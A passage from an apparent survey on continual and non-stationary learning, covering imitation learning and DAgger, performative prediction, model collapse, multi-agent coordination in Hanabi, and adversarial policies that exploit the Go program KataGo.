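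The practical measure would not reward the loop for long if the predictor could learn it. But it subtracts the errors of a learning predictor from those of a frozen one, so the benefit of continuing to learn is built into the score. We therefore can't use it to judge whether an agent with some other goal should keep learning. For example, a robot that surveys wildlife could raise its interactivity by driving in ever-changing spirals without identifying any animals.

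Lewandowski and colleagues' central thesis is that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, which they call speculative and philosophical. They recommend the measure as a test for learning algorithms and as a possible extra reward to encourage exploration, but do not suggest that it should replace other goals. Both uses are reasonable, since a test can be informative without measuring anything that people want for its own sake.

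They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour at or below that level. Their own results make this doubtful for the practical measure. Deep linear networks scored best, but no linear network can learn the XOR rule from the red-pixel example, however long it trains, so an agent can keep changing without being able to represent a useful policy.

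### Models with capacity to spare

The opposing view is that large models will eventually fit the world well enough. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

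They gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer functions can solve many tasks than can solve only a few, larger networks are more likely to contain the best representation if one exists, and deep networks tend to find simple functions that fit the data. If they are right, an agent trained in a sufficiently good learned simulator should work in the real world without further learning.

Agreement between models is only indirect evidence that they are accurate, because models trained on similar data can share the same errors. A more basic difficulty is that an agent can know the world's rules without knowing its current state. An agent that knows exactly how the button and switch work still can't see the switch, and extra capacity wouldn't supply the missing information. If the switch had a 25% chance of flipping at each step, an agent that presses until it loses and then waits would earn at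 most about 0.16 points per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that sees the switch. If the chance were 50%, the results of past presses wouldn't help predict the next one.

Capacity does help when past observations contain information about the hidden conditions. A large model can keep a long record of recent events and use it to infer which conditions hold now. It may then respond to change without updating its parameters, as the button agent with memory did. Much depends on whether the hidden conditions that affect reward are few enough, and change slowly enough, for the agent to infer them in time.

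Some tasks clearly fit within existing capacity. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program whose creators proved that it plays perfectly, so further learning cannot improve its policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* leaves the general question open, but predicts that the world will remain too big for agents in the short run and will probably become smaller relative to them in the long run.

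Which view is right also affects the choice of learning methods. According to Amii's summary, Javed showed that algorithms that work well when a network has more parameters than it needs can fail when it has too few. He favoured algorithms that use little computation and never stop learning. If the big world hypothesis is false for some task, there is much less reason to prefer such algorithms for it.

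### Classifications of change

In their 2020 survey *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues classify non-stationarity by its scope and its driver. The scope is the part of the decision process that changes, such as the rewards, the available actions, the transitions between states or the way states produce observations. The driver is passive if the change happens whatever the agent does, active if the agent's actions cause it, and hybrid if both play a part.

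Behdin and colleagues instead list four sources of change that an agent faces after deployment: the effects of its own actions, changes in the environment's dynamics from outside causes, changes in its goals, and "emergent novelty", meaning situations that did not occur in training. The table applies both classifications to the wildlife robot.

| Event | Scope | Driver | Source in Behdin and colleagues' list |
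|---|---|---|---|
| Animals learn to avoid the robot | Transitions | Active | The agent's own actions |
| A drought empties the waterholes | Transitions | Passive | Environment dynamics |
| The camera lens becomes scratched | Observations | Passive | Environment dynamics |
| The owners start to reward only rare species | Rewards | Passive | Goals |
| The robot meets a native species that was missing from its training data | None | None | Emergent novelty |

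When the decision process itself changes, scope and driver describe the change more precisely than Behdin and colleagues' list does. For example, they distinguish a scratched lens from a drought, while the list puts both under environment dynamics even though the remedies are different. The list's categories can also overlap in practice. In their example of the taxi service Lyft, assigning a driver to a passenger moves that driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Demand also varies with the time of day and the season, and a large concert can produce a pattern of requests that is new to the system.

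Emergent novelty doesn't require non-stationarity. The native species may have been in the reserve all along, and a fixed MDP with a billion states will produce such surprises if training covered only a million of them. Behdin and colleagues regard novelty as inevitable, partly because Lewandowski and colleagues proved that no embedded agent can produce every behaviour. That proof doesn't show that an agent will ever need the behaviours it can't produce. A stronger reason to expect novelty is that training is finite and the world is varied.

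The distinction affects how much prior learning can help. A robot that has learned what animals have in common may recognise a species it has never seen. But it cannot work out that its owners now want only rare species unless its observations or rewards indicate the change.

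## Changes caused by the learner's own actions

The animals that learned to avoid the wildlife robot were reacting to the robot itself. In the classification above, this kind of change has an active driver, but it does not require an opponent. A learner can reach states that its training data never covered, influence the outcomes it is trying to predict, or produce outputs that end up in the training data of later models. More data from the old distribution helps with only some of these changes.

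### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

In imitation learning, an agent learns a policy from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the states the expert visited as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Suppose a ranger steers the wildlife robot along a forest track many times, always near the middle. The robot learns to copy her with an error rate of 1%. When it drives alone, it sooner or later steers wrongly and ends up on the verge. The ranger never drove there, so no recording shows how to get back, and the robot is likely to err again and drift further.

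This is a covariate shift. The distribution of states changes from the training states, which the ranger visited, to the states the robot visits in deployment, but the right action in each state stays the same.

The classic analysis is by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let *T* be the number of steps and ε the learner's error rate on the expert's states. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost of a policy. If π\* is the expert's policy and π the learner's, then

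$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the extra cost is at most 100, the maximum possible over 100 steps, so the bound allows complete failure. If mistakes did not affect later states, we would expect only *T*ε = 1 mistake.

A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose the robot gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is $1-0.99^t$, and adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 wrong steps. The average on a 10-step route is about 0.53, so a route ten times as long produces about seventy times as many mistakes.

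More recordings of the same kind would delay the first mistake, but they would still contain nothing about the verge. To reduce the expected number of wrong steps to one, the error rate on the ranger's states would have to fall to about 0.02%, a fiftieth of what it was.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues solve this by collecting labels in the states the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), starts with behaviour cloning. The robot then drives, and the ranger labels each state it reaches with the action she would have taken. The robot trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

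After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+\text{a constant}$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error any single policy could achieve on the states from all *N* rounds, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof works by replacing the learner with the expert one step at a time, for all *T* steps. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most *u* times the chance that the two disagree at that step.

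If *u* is 1 and $\varepsilon_N$ is 0.01, the extra cost over 100 steps is 1 plus the constant, compared with up to 100 for plain imitation. But if there is a ravine beside the track, one wrong turn can ruin the whole run even for an expert. Then *u* is close to *T*, and the bound is quadratic in *T* again. $\varepsilon_N$ may also be higher than ε, because one policy has to handle both the track and the verge.

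DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. from images. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program, which can label as many states as needed. But a human expert has to keep judging situations created by the learner's driving, which is slower and sometimes impossible.

### When recordings of the expert are enough

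For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument for interactive methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the gap between the two approaches can disappear. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner according to how low a probability it gave to the expert's action. If *R* is the largest possible total reward, *n* the number of recorded runs and |Π| the number of candidate policies, the expected reward that the learner loses relative to the expert is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

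$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

When each step can earn up to one point, the maximum reward *R* equals the number of steps *T*, so the loss grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². With 1,000 candidate policies, about 8,500 runs guarantee with 95% confidence that the loss is at most 1% of the maximum reward, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance ρ of any disagreement during a run is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The learner loses at most *R*ρ. When the error rate is 1% per step over 100 steps, ρ depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. If one run in a hundred is wrong throughout, ρ is 1% and the learner loses at most one point. If the errors occur independently, 63% of runs contain at least one, and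 the learner could lose up to 63 points. Minimising the logarithmic loss fits the probabilities of whole runs, and Foster and colleagues prove that ρ then falls in proportion to 1/*n*, regardless of how long the runs are.

The result depends on three conditions: the expert must always choose the same action in the same state, the candidate policies must include the expert's, and the policy must share its parameters across steps, as a single network does. If the learner needs a separate rule for every step, the quadratic dependence returns and DAgger can still help. When the expert's choices are partly random, the number of runs needed can also grow with the square of *T*, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the three conditions, no interactive method can do better in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game,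 the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

Real experts often violate the condition about candidate policies. A ranger who steers by sounds the robot cannot hear follows a policy the robot cannot represent, however many runs she records. Foster and colleagues accept that such mismatches may matter and think the instabilities practitioners report are probably real. So more data from the old distribution always helps an imitator somewhat, and it is all the imitator needs when the conditions hold. Otherwise, labels from the states the learner reaches will probably help more.

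### Predictions that change the outcome

An imitator changes which inputs it receives. A predictor can also change the labels. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence what they predict. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

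$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model.

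Suppose a website forecasts attendance at a small market, and people prefer busy markets. If the forecast is θ, attendance has a mean of 10 + 0.5θ, with random variation of a fixed size. The website retrains by setting its next forecast to the average attendance under the current one, which minimises the squared error.

| Round | Forecast | Mean attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
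| 2 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 |

The gap between the forecast and 20 halves each round. A forecast of 20 is stable because it produces a mean attendance of 20. Retraining diverges whenever the factor exceeds 1. With a factor of 1.5 instead of 0.5, for example, the forecasts would run 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the data, meaning the furthest the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Distance here is the average amount by which outcomes have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. Let γ > 0 be the loss function's minimum curvature, and let β be the fastest rate at which its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

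$$s<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

and each round leaves at most a fraction *s*β/γ of the remaining distance. For the market, β and γ are both 2 and *s* is 0.5, so the gap halves.

"Performative Prediction" also shows that retraining may never settle if any of these assumptions fails. One of its examples could describe a road. If the forecast chance of a jam is below one half, everyone takes the road and it jams. Otherwise everyone avoids it and it stays clear. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, which are both always wrong and have a squared error of 1. The performatively optimal forecast, which has the lowest error once drivers have reacted to it, is one half, with a squared error of 0.25.

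The theorem does not directly cover deep networks, because their loss is not usually convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, as in the market example. This is also more natural, since visitors see the forecast, not the parameters.

### Stable forecasts that are not optimal

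For the market, the stable forecast is also optimal, because the random variation has a fixed size. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the stable and optimal forecasts differ. With one choice of numbers, the model forecasts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, while the actual probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ.

| Forecast | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
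|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which more than offsets the inaccuracy. Similarly, a bank could reduce its prediction error by charging rates so high that nearly every borrower defaults. Performative risk measures how well a model predicts, so a low value does not mean that anyone is better off.

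Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the two can be far apart in general, and gives conditions under which a developer can minimise the performative risk directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

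The framework assumes that using the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. This is doubtful for a recommendation system that, as Behdin and colleagues describe, changes its users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content. A year later, the same model would be making recommendations to users with different preferences.

The market's forecaster needs data collected under different forecasts. If mean attendance is a linear function of the forecast, the first two rounds are enough to work out the rule and forecast 20 next. More data from the old distribution does not help. A million attendance records from days with a forecast of 0 would establish precisely that the mean on such days is 10, but would not reveal the mean on days with a forecast of 20. Pooling old and new records would even slow the forecast's approach to 20. If every round contributed equally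 many records, the forecast after ten rounds would be 16.5, compared with 19.98 when the forecaster uses only the latest round. On the road, however, pooling would help, because it would stop the forecast from swinging and keep it near one half.

### Training on generated data

A generative model produces new text or images that resemble its training data. If people publish its output on the web and developers collect training data there, later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. The training distribution then moves away from the distribution that people want a model to match, even if the latter stays the same.

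*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the degradation that occurs when models are trained on data generated by earlier models. The models first lose rare cases, and later produce output that bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one wildlife photo in a thousand shows a rare deer, and a model reproduces all the proportions perfectly. If it generates a thousand photos, the chance that none shows the deer is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. A successor trained only on those photos cannot learn that the deer exists, and neither can any model after it. Other animals disappear in the same way until only one is left. Limits on what a model can represent and biases in how it learns add errors, which can speed up the process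 or partly offset it. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

The researchers then fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, and trained each later generation on text from the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers generated the training text by searching for highly probable continuations, which itself removes unusual text, so the search may have caused some of the loss. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

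### Keeping the original data

In most early experiments, each generation's data replaced everything before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the web accumulate instead. They compared the two cases for linear regression, where each model labels the inputs for the next and adds fresh noise. If *c* is the first model's error, the error of the *n*th model is

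$$E_{\text{replace}}=c\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

When data accumulate, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the dataset when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error, and the sum of these additions never exceeds about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of *c*. The middle row is a control in which generated data replace the old data but the dataset grows as fast as it does under accumulation.

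| Training data | 1st model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest generated batch only, growing in size | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all generated batches | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters gave similar results. Test loss rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones. The "real" data were children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so the experiment tested the effect of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it. A model of molecule shapes also held steady when data accumulated. An image model trained on faces was a partial exception, because its error still rose slowly. Its faces kept major features but lost details such as glasses.

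### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

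Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 reply, conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely, because developers do not delete all their old data after training each model. They calculate that in a simple resampling model with a dataset as large as the web, complete collapse would take trillions of generations. But that is how long it would take for all variety to disappear, and the rare deer can vanish in one generation. They still expect the loss of rare data to be a real problem, and say that nobody knows how much will be lost or how fast.

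The dispute is also about whether generated data reduce the value of collecting more. In *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a regression model can stop improving with larger training sets when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. This is consistent with the result on accumulation. If 1% of the labels are too high by 10, the average label is too high by 0.1 however many labels there are. This constant error is bounded, so it is not collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, but it still prevents further improvement.

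*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) gives the most precise account of when keeping the original data is enough to prevent collapse. It studies models that choose the parameters under which the accumulated data are most probable. If the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters and some other standard conditions hold, every generation stays close to the truth even as the share of real data falls towards zero. The batches need to grow only very slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs cases where these conditions fail, in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though all the original data are still in the training set. These cases are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately, but the cases show that keeping the original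 data does not always prevent collapse.

Evidence from larger language models is mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on synthetic text does not necessarily harm a model. Most of the benefits came from rephrased web text, while generated textbook-style text often made models worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text. These results cover only one round, so they do not show what happens over many generations.

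Work from 2026 has mostly focused on how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more is needed than earlier studies implied, and that adding a small fixed share in each round may not be enough. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep and the growth of the dataset. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe collapse as inevitable when training uses no real data, and list watermarks that identify generated text among the possible remedies. The two sides are now closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that training only on generated data is harmful and that original data help.

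More data from the old distribution therefore directly remedies model collapse. The original photos still show correctly how common the deer is, whereas the old records in the market example were of little use because the forecast had changed the market itself. An archive goes out of date as the world changes, so Shumailov and colleagues recommend continuing to collect new data from people as well as preserving the old.

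### Every better policy changes the data

In reinforcement learning, successful learning normally changes the training data. Once the wildlife robot learns that waterholes attract animals, for example, most of its new photos will show waterholes.

Some algorithms cannot directly use data collected under an earlier policy. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system trained with a policy-gradient method. Such a method estimates how a small change in the policy would alter the average reward, and it needs actions chosen by the current policy to do so. Each update therefore makes the earlier records out of date, and the developers collect new ones in cycles of one and a half to two hours.

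Importance weights can correct for the difference, as they did for the clinic's old records, but only over short runs of actions. Suppose an old policy turned left half of the time and a new one does so 90% of the time. A recorded left turn gets a weight of 1.8, but a run of twenty left turns gets a weight of $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000. The old policy would produce such a run about once in a million attempts, and the new one about once in eight. The weight is undefined for an action that the old policy never took.

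More data from an old policy therefore helps when that policy often took the actions that the new one is likely to take. It can also help an agent that learns a model of its environment. If the environment's rules are fixed, its transition probabilities are the same under every policy, so old records remain valid evidence about them. But the robot can't learn which animals live on the hilltops from a million visits to waterholes. It has to go to the hilltops, even if the trip has a low expected value under its current policy.

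## Changes caused by other agents

Even after the wildlife robot had explored every hilltop and settled on a policy, its data would still change if another agent in the reserve was learning. Poachers might work out its routes, or a second survey robot might start to visit the same waterholes. Khetarpal and colleagues remark that much of the non-stationarity people experience seems to come from living among huge numbers of agents who change their behaviour for unknown reasons.

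### One agent's view of a game

The rules of a game with several agents can be fixed, in the sense that the next state *s′* always has the same probability given the state *s*, our agent's action *a* and the other agents' actions *b*. If each other agent *j* chooses its action using its own policy $\pi^j_t$, our agent effectively faces the rule

$$P_t(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\Big[\prod_j \pi^j_t(b_j\mid s)\Big]\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

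The last factor is the rules of the game. The weights in square brackets are the other agents' policies at time *t*, so the average generally changes when those agents learn to choose differently. As with the button and hidden switch, a larger state would make the rule fixed. Here, however, that state would have to include the other agents' parameters and learning algorithms, and an agent about as large as each of its neighbours cannot store them all.

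In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose the opponent shows heads 70% of the time. A matcher who learns this and always shows heads wins 70% of rounds. If the opponent switches to showing tails 70% of the time, the same policy wins 30%. Training on a million more rounds from before the switch would not have helped, because showing heads was the best policy in that period.

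### Learners that chase each other

The matcher can relearn and switch to tails, but the opponent can then switch to heads. If each player always chooses the best reply to the other's last move, they cycle through all four combinations of heads and tails.

Learning in small steps doesn't fix this. Let *p* be the matcher's chance of showing heads and *q* the opponent's. The matcher wins with probability

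$$W=pq+(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12+2\,(p-\tfrac12)(q-\tfrac12)$$

If both players adjust at the same time, each in the direction that improves its own chances, the updates with step size η are

$$p\leftarrow p+2\eta\,(q-\tfrac12),\qquad q\leftarrow q-2\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)$$

Each round multiplies the squared distance from the point *p* = *q* = ½ by 1 + 4η². The players therefore spiral slowly away from this point, although each always moves in the right direction given what the other is doing now.

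The point in the middle is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. At *p* = ½ the matcher wins half of all rounds whatever the opponent does, so no change in the opponent's behaviour can lower its win rate. But it also wins only half of its rounds against the opponent who shows heads 70% of the time. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy gives this kind of worst-case guarantee.

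The guarantee no longer holds when the players have the same goal. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which both players receive the same payoff.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent plays B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
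| **Agent plays C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both playing A is an equilibrium, and so is both playing B. But an agent that learned to play A gets −2 when it meets one that learned to play B. If half of a large population plays A and half plays B, the average payoff is zero, while an agent playing C would earn 1 with any partner. An agent therefore can't rely on a policy just because it belongs to an equilibrium, since its partner's policy may belong to a different one.

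### Partners never met before

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, which had no chance to agree on conventions. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method whose agents do well in cross-play without further learning.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains its solution with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match only a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever.

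Other-Play finds that lever by training the agent with a partner that follows the same policy under a random relabelling φ of the game:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here *J* is the expected total reward, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is one such relabelling, so a policy that depends on telling them apart fails during training. The designer has to know these symmetries in advance.

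The main test of Other-Play was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give limited hints about colour or rank. Agents trained by self-play develop private codes. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Relabelling the colours doesn't change the game, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player.

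| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so nobody could have predicted the drop to 2.52 from them. Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A high cross-play score between agents trained the same way is therefore weak evidence that they will play well with people.

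For two-player Hanabi, cross-play between runs of the same method is now close to solved. Forkel and colleagues used a standard algorithm, gave the agents a larger bonus for acting randomly in training, and had them always take their most probable action in the test. Raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, almost equal to the self-play score of 24.48. This is probably because a private code helps little when the partner often acts at random. In Yokai, a newer benchmark game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

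Nearly all these tests pair runs of a single program, whereas real strangers would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying details of the code, and kept the 11 versions of Other-Play that played Yokai competently. Average scores were 4.89 when paired runs used the same version and 4.85 when they used different versions, so differences in code did no measurable harm, though all versions used the same method.

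People do not use that method. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, describe playing Hanabi with human partners as an unsolved problem, although agents play almost perfectly with copies of themselves. They built a standard test using artificial partners trained on more than 147,000 human games. They released only 3,079 of the games to other researchers, to encourage methods that need little human data.

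Language models share a large stock of human knowledge, which might help them in such games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob, without losing points, by switching a light on or off. Bob then names the animal, and both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can instead give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a net score of 5. The light is the better choice only if Bob is more than 75% likely to read it correctly, and two strangers have no agreed code.

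Frontier models from different companies averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the usual signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option. Newer models show no consistent improvement. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to show the animal, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

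A short text telling all the models to avoid arbitrary conventions led them to choose the safe option consistently. It also reduced GPT-5.2's failures in five of nine games. Like Other-Play, this approach relies on designers agreeing beforehand on a general principle, but not on how to play any particular game.

### Opponents that search for weaknesses

An unfamiliar partner in Hanabi wants the team to succeed, but an opponent may look for the situations in which an agent does worst. The agent's average performance against ordinary opponents can therefore be a very misleading guide to how it will do against such an opponent.

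In the best-known demonstration, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

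The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. This is a covariate shift, like the one the imitating robot faced when it strayed from the forest track, except that here an opponent causes the shift on purpose.

Go has an equilibrium policy that no opponent could exploit, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. But the game is too large to compute that policy, and Wang and colleagues show that self-play in practice can produce a policy that is far from equilibrium even though it beats every human professional.

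Later attempts at defence have helped only partly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- **Training on examples of the known attack.** The defended program never lost to the original adversary. After further training against the new defence, the adversary won 92% of games.
- **Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence.** The final program beat the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Another attacker still won 42% at 65,536.
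- **A different kind of neural network.** According to Scientific American, a new attack beat it in 78% of games.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the old one, which people can easily recognise and counter. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits may never discover certain mistakes. The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026. Their strength alone does not show that they are safe from such attacks, since the network that lost in 2022 was already far better than any person.

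### Groups in which everyone adapts

The unfamiliar partner and the frozen Go program both have fixed policies during a test. A group whose members all learn is harder to prepare for, because a way of adapting that works with a fixed partner can fail with one that also adapts.

Agents that adapt to each other have to coordinate how they adapt as well as what they do. Suppose two agents choose repeatedly from ten equal levers and succeed when they choose the same one. If one agent always pulls the same lever, the other can match it from the second round onwards by copying its last choice. If they start on different levers and both copy, they swap levers every round and never match. If each copies with probability one half and otherwise keeps its own lever, there is a 50% chance in each round that exactly one of them moves, so they need two attempts on average to match.

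Agents that adapt to each other can accumulate skills instead of cycling through the same strategies, although this is impossible in matching pennies. In the nine rounds of Go training, attackers and defenders both learned to beat their opponents from all previous rounds.

Experiments with groups of language models mostly concern teams that mix different models. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports on Hanabi teams of two to five models that combined one Grok 3 Mini with one or more copies of o4-mini. With copies of itself, Grok 3 Mini averages 14.9 and o4-mini averages 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these averages, without the collapse that is common among self-play agents. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from a single pair of models, and their scores are so far below 24 that they may have had few elaborate codes that could conflict. When Hayler and colleagues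 tested language models on a smaller version of Hanabi, however, most failures came from conventions that only one player assumed.

These models' parameters were fixed, so they could adapt only by using what had happened earlier in the game. Even this kind of adaptation can conflict with caution towards strangers. In games where agents could form a convention as they played, the shared text that had helped with the cat and dog made them keep choosing the safe option instead of forming one. Neither experiment shows what happens when every model in a group keeps training on its interactions with the others.

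### Training with a wide population

One could object that unfamiliar agents are unfamiliar only because training was too narrow. An agent trained with a wide enough population has already met every type of partner, so a new partner is another draw from a known distribution. This is correct if future partners are independent draws from the training population, for the same reason that average risk over known domains is ordinary risk under a mixture.

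There is evidence that variety in training helps. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes a method that selects challenging combinations of game layout and partner for training. On average over five test layouts, agents trained this way did better with unfamiliar AI partners than agents trained by the alternative methods. Two methods that select by regret did worse than random selection, which the paper attributes to regret being a poor guide in cooperative games.

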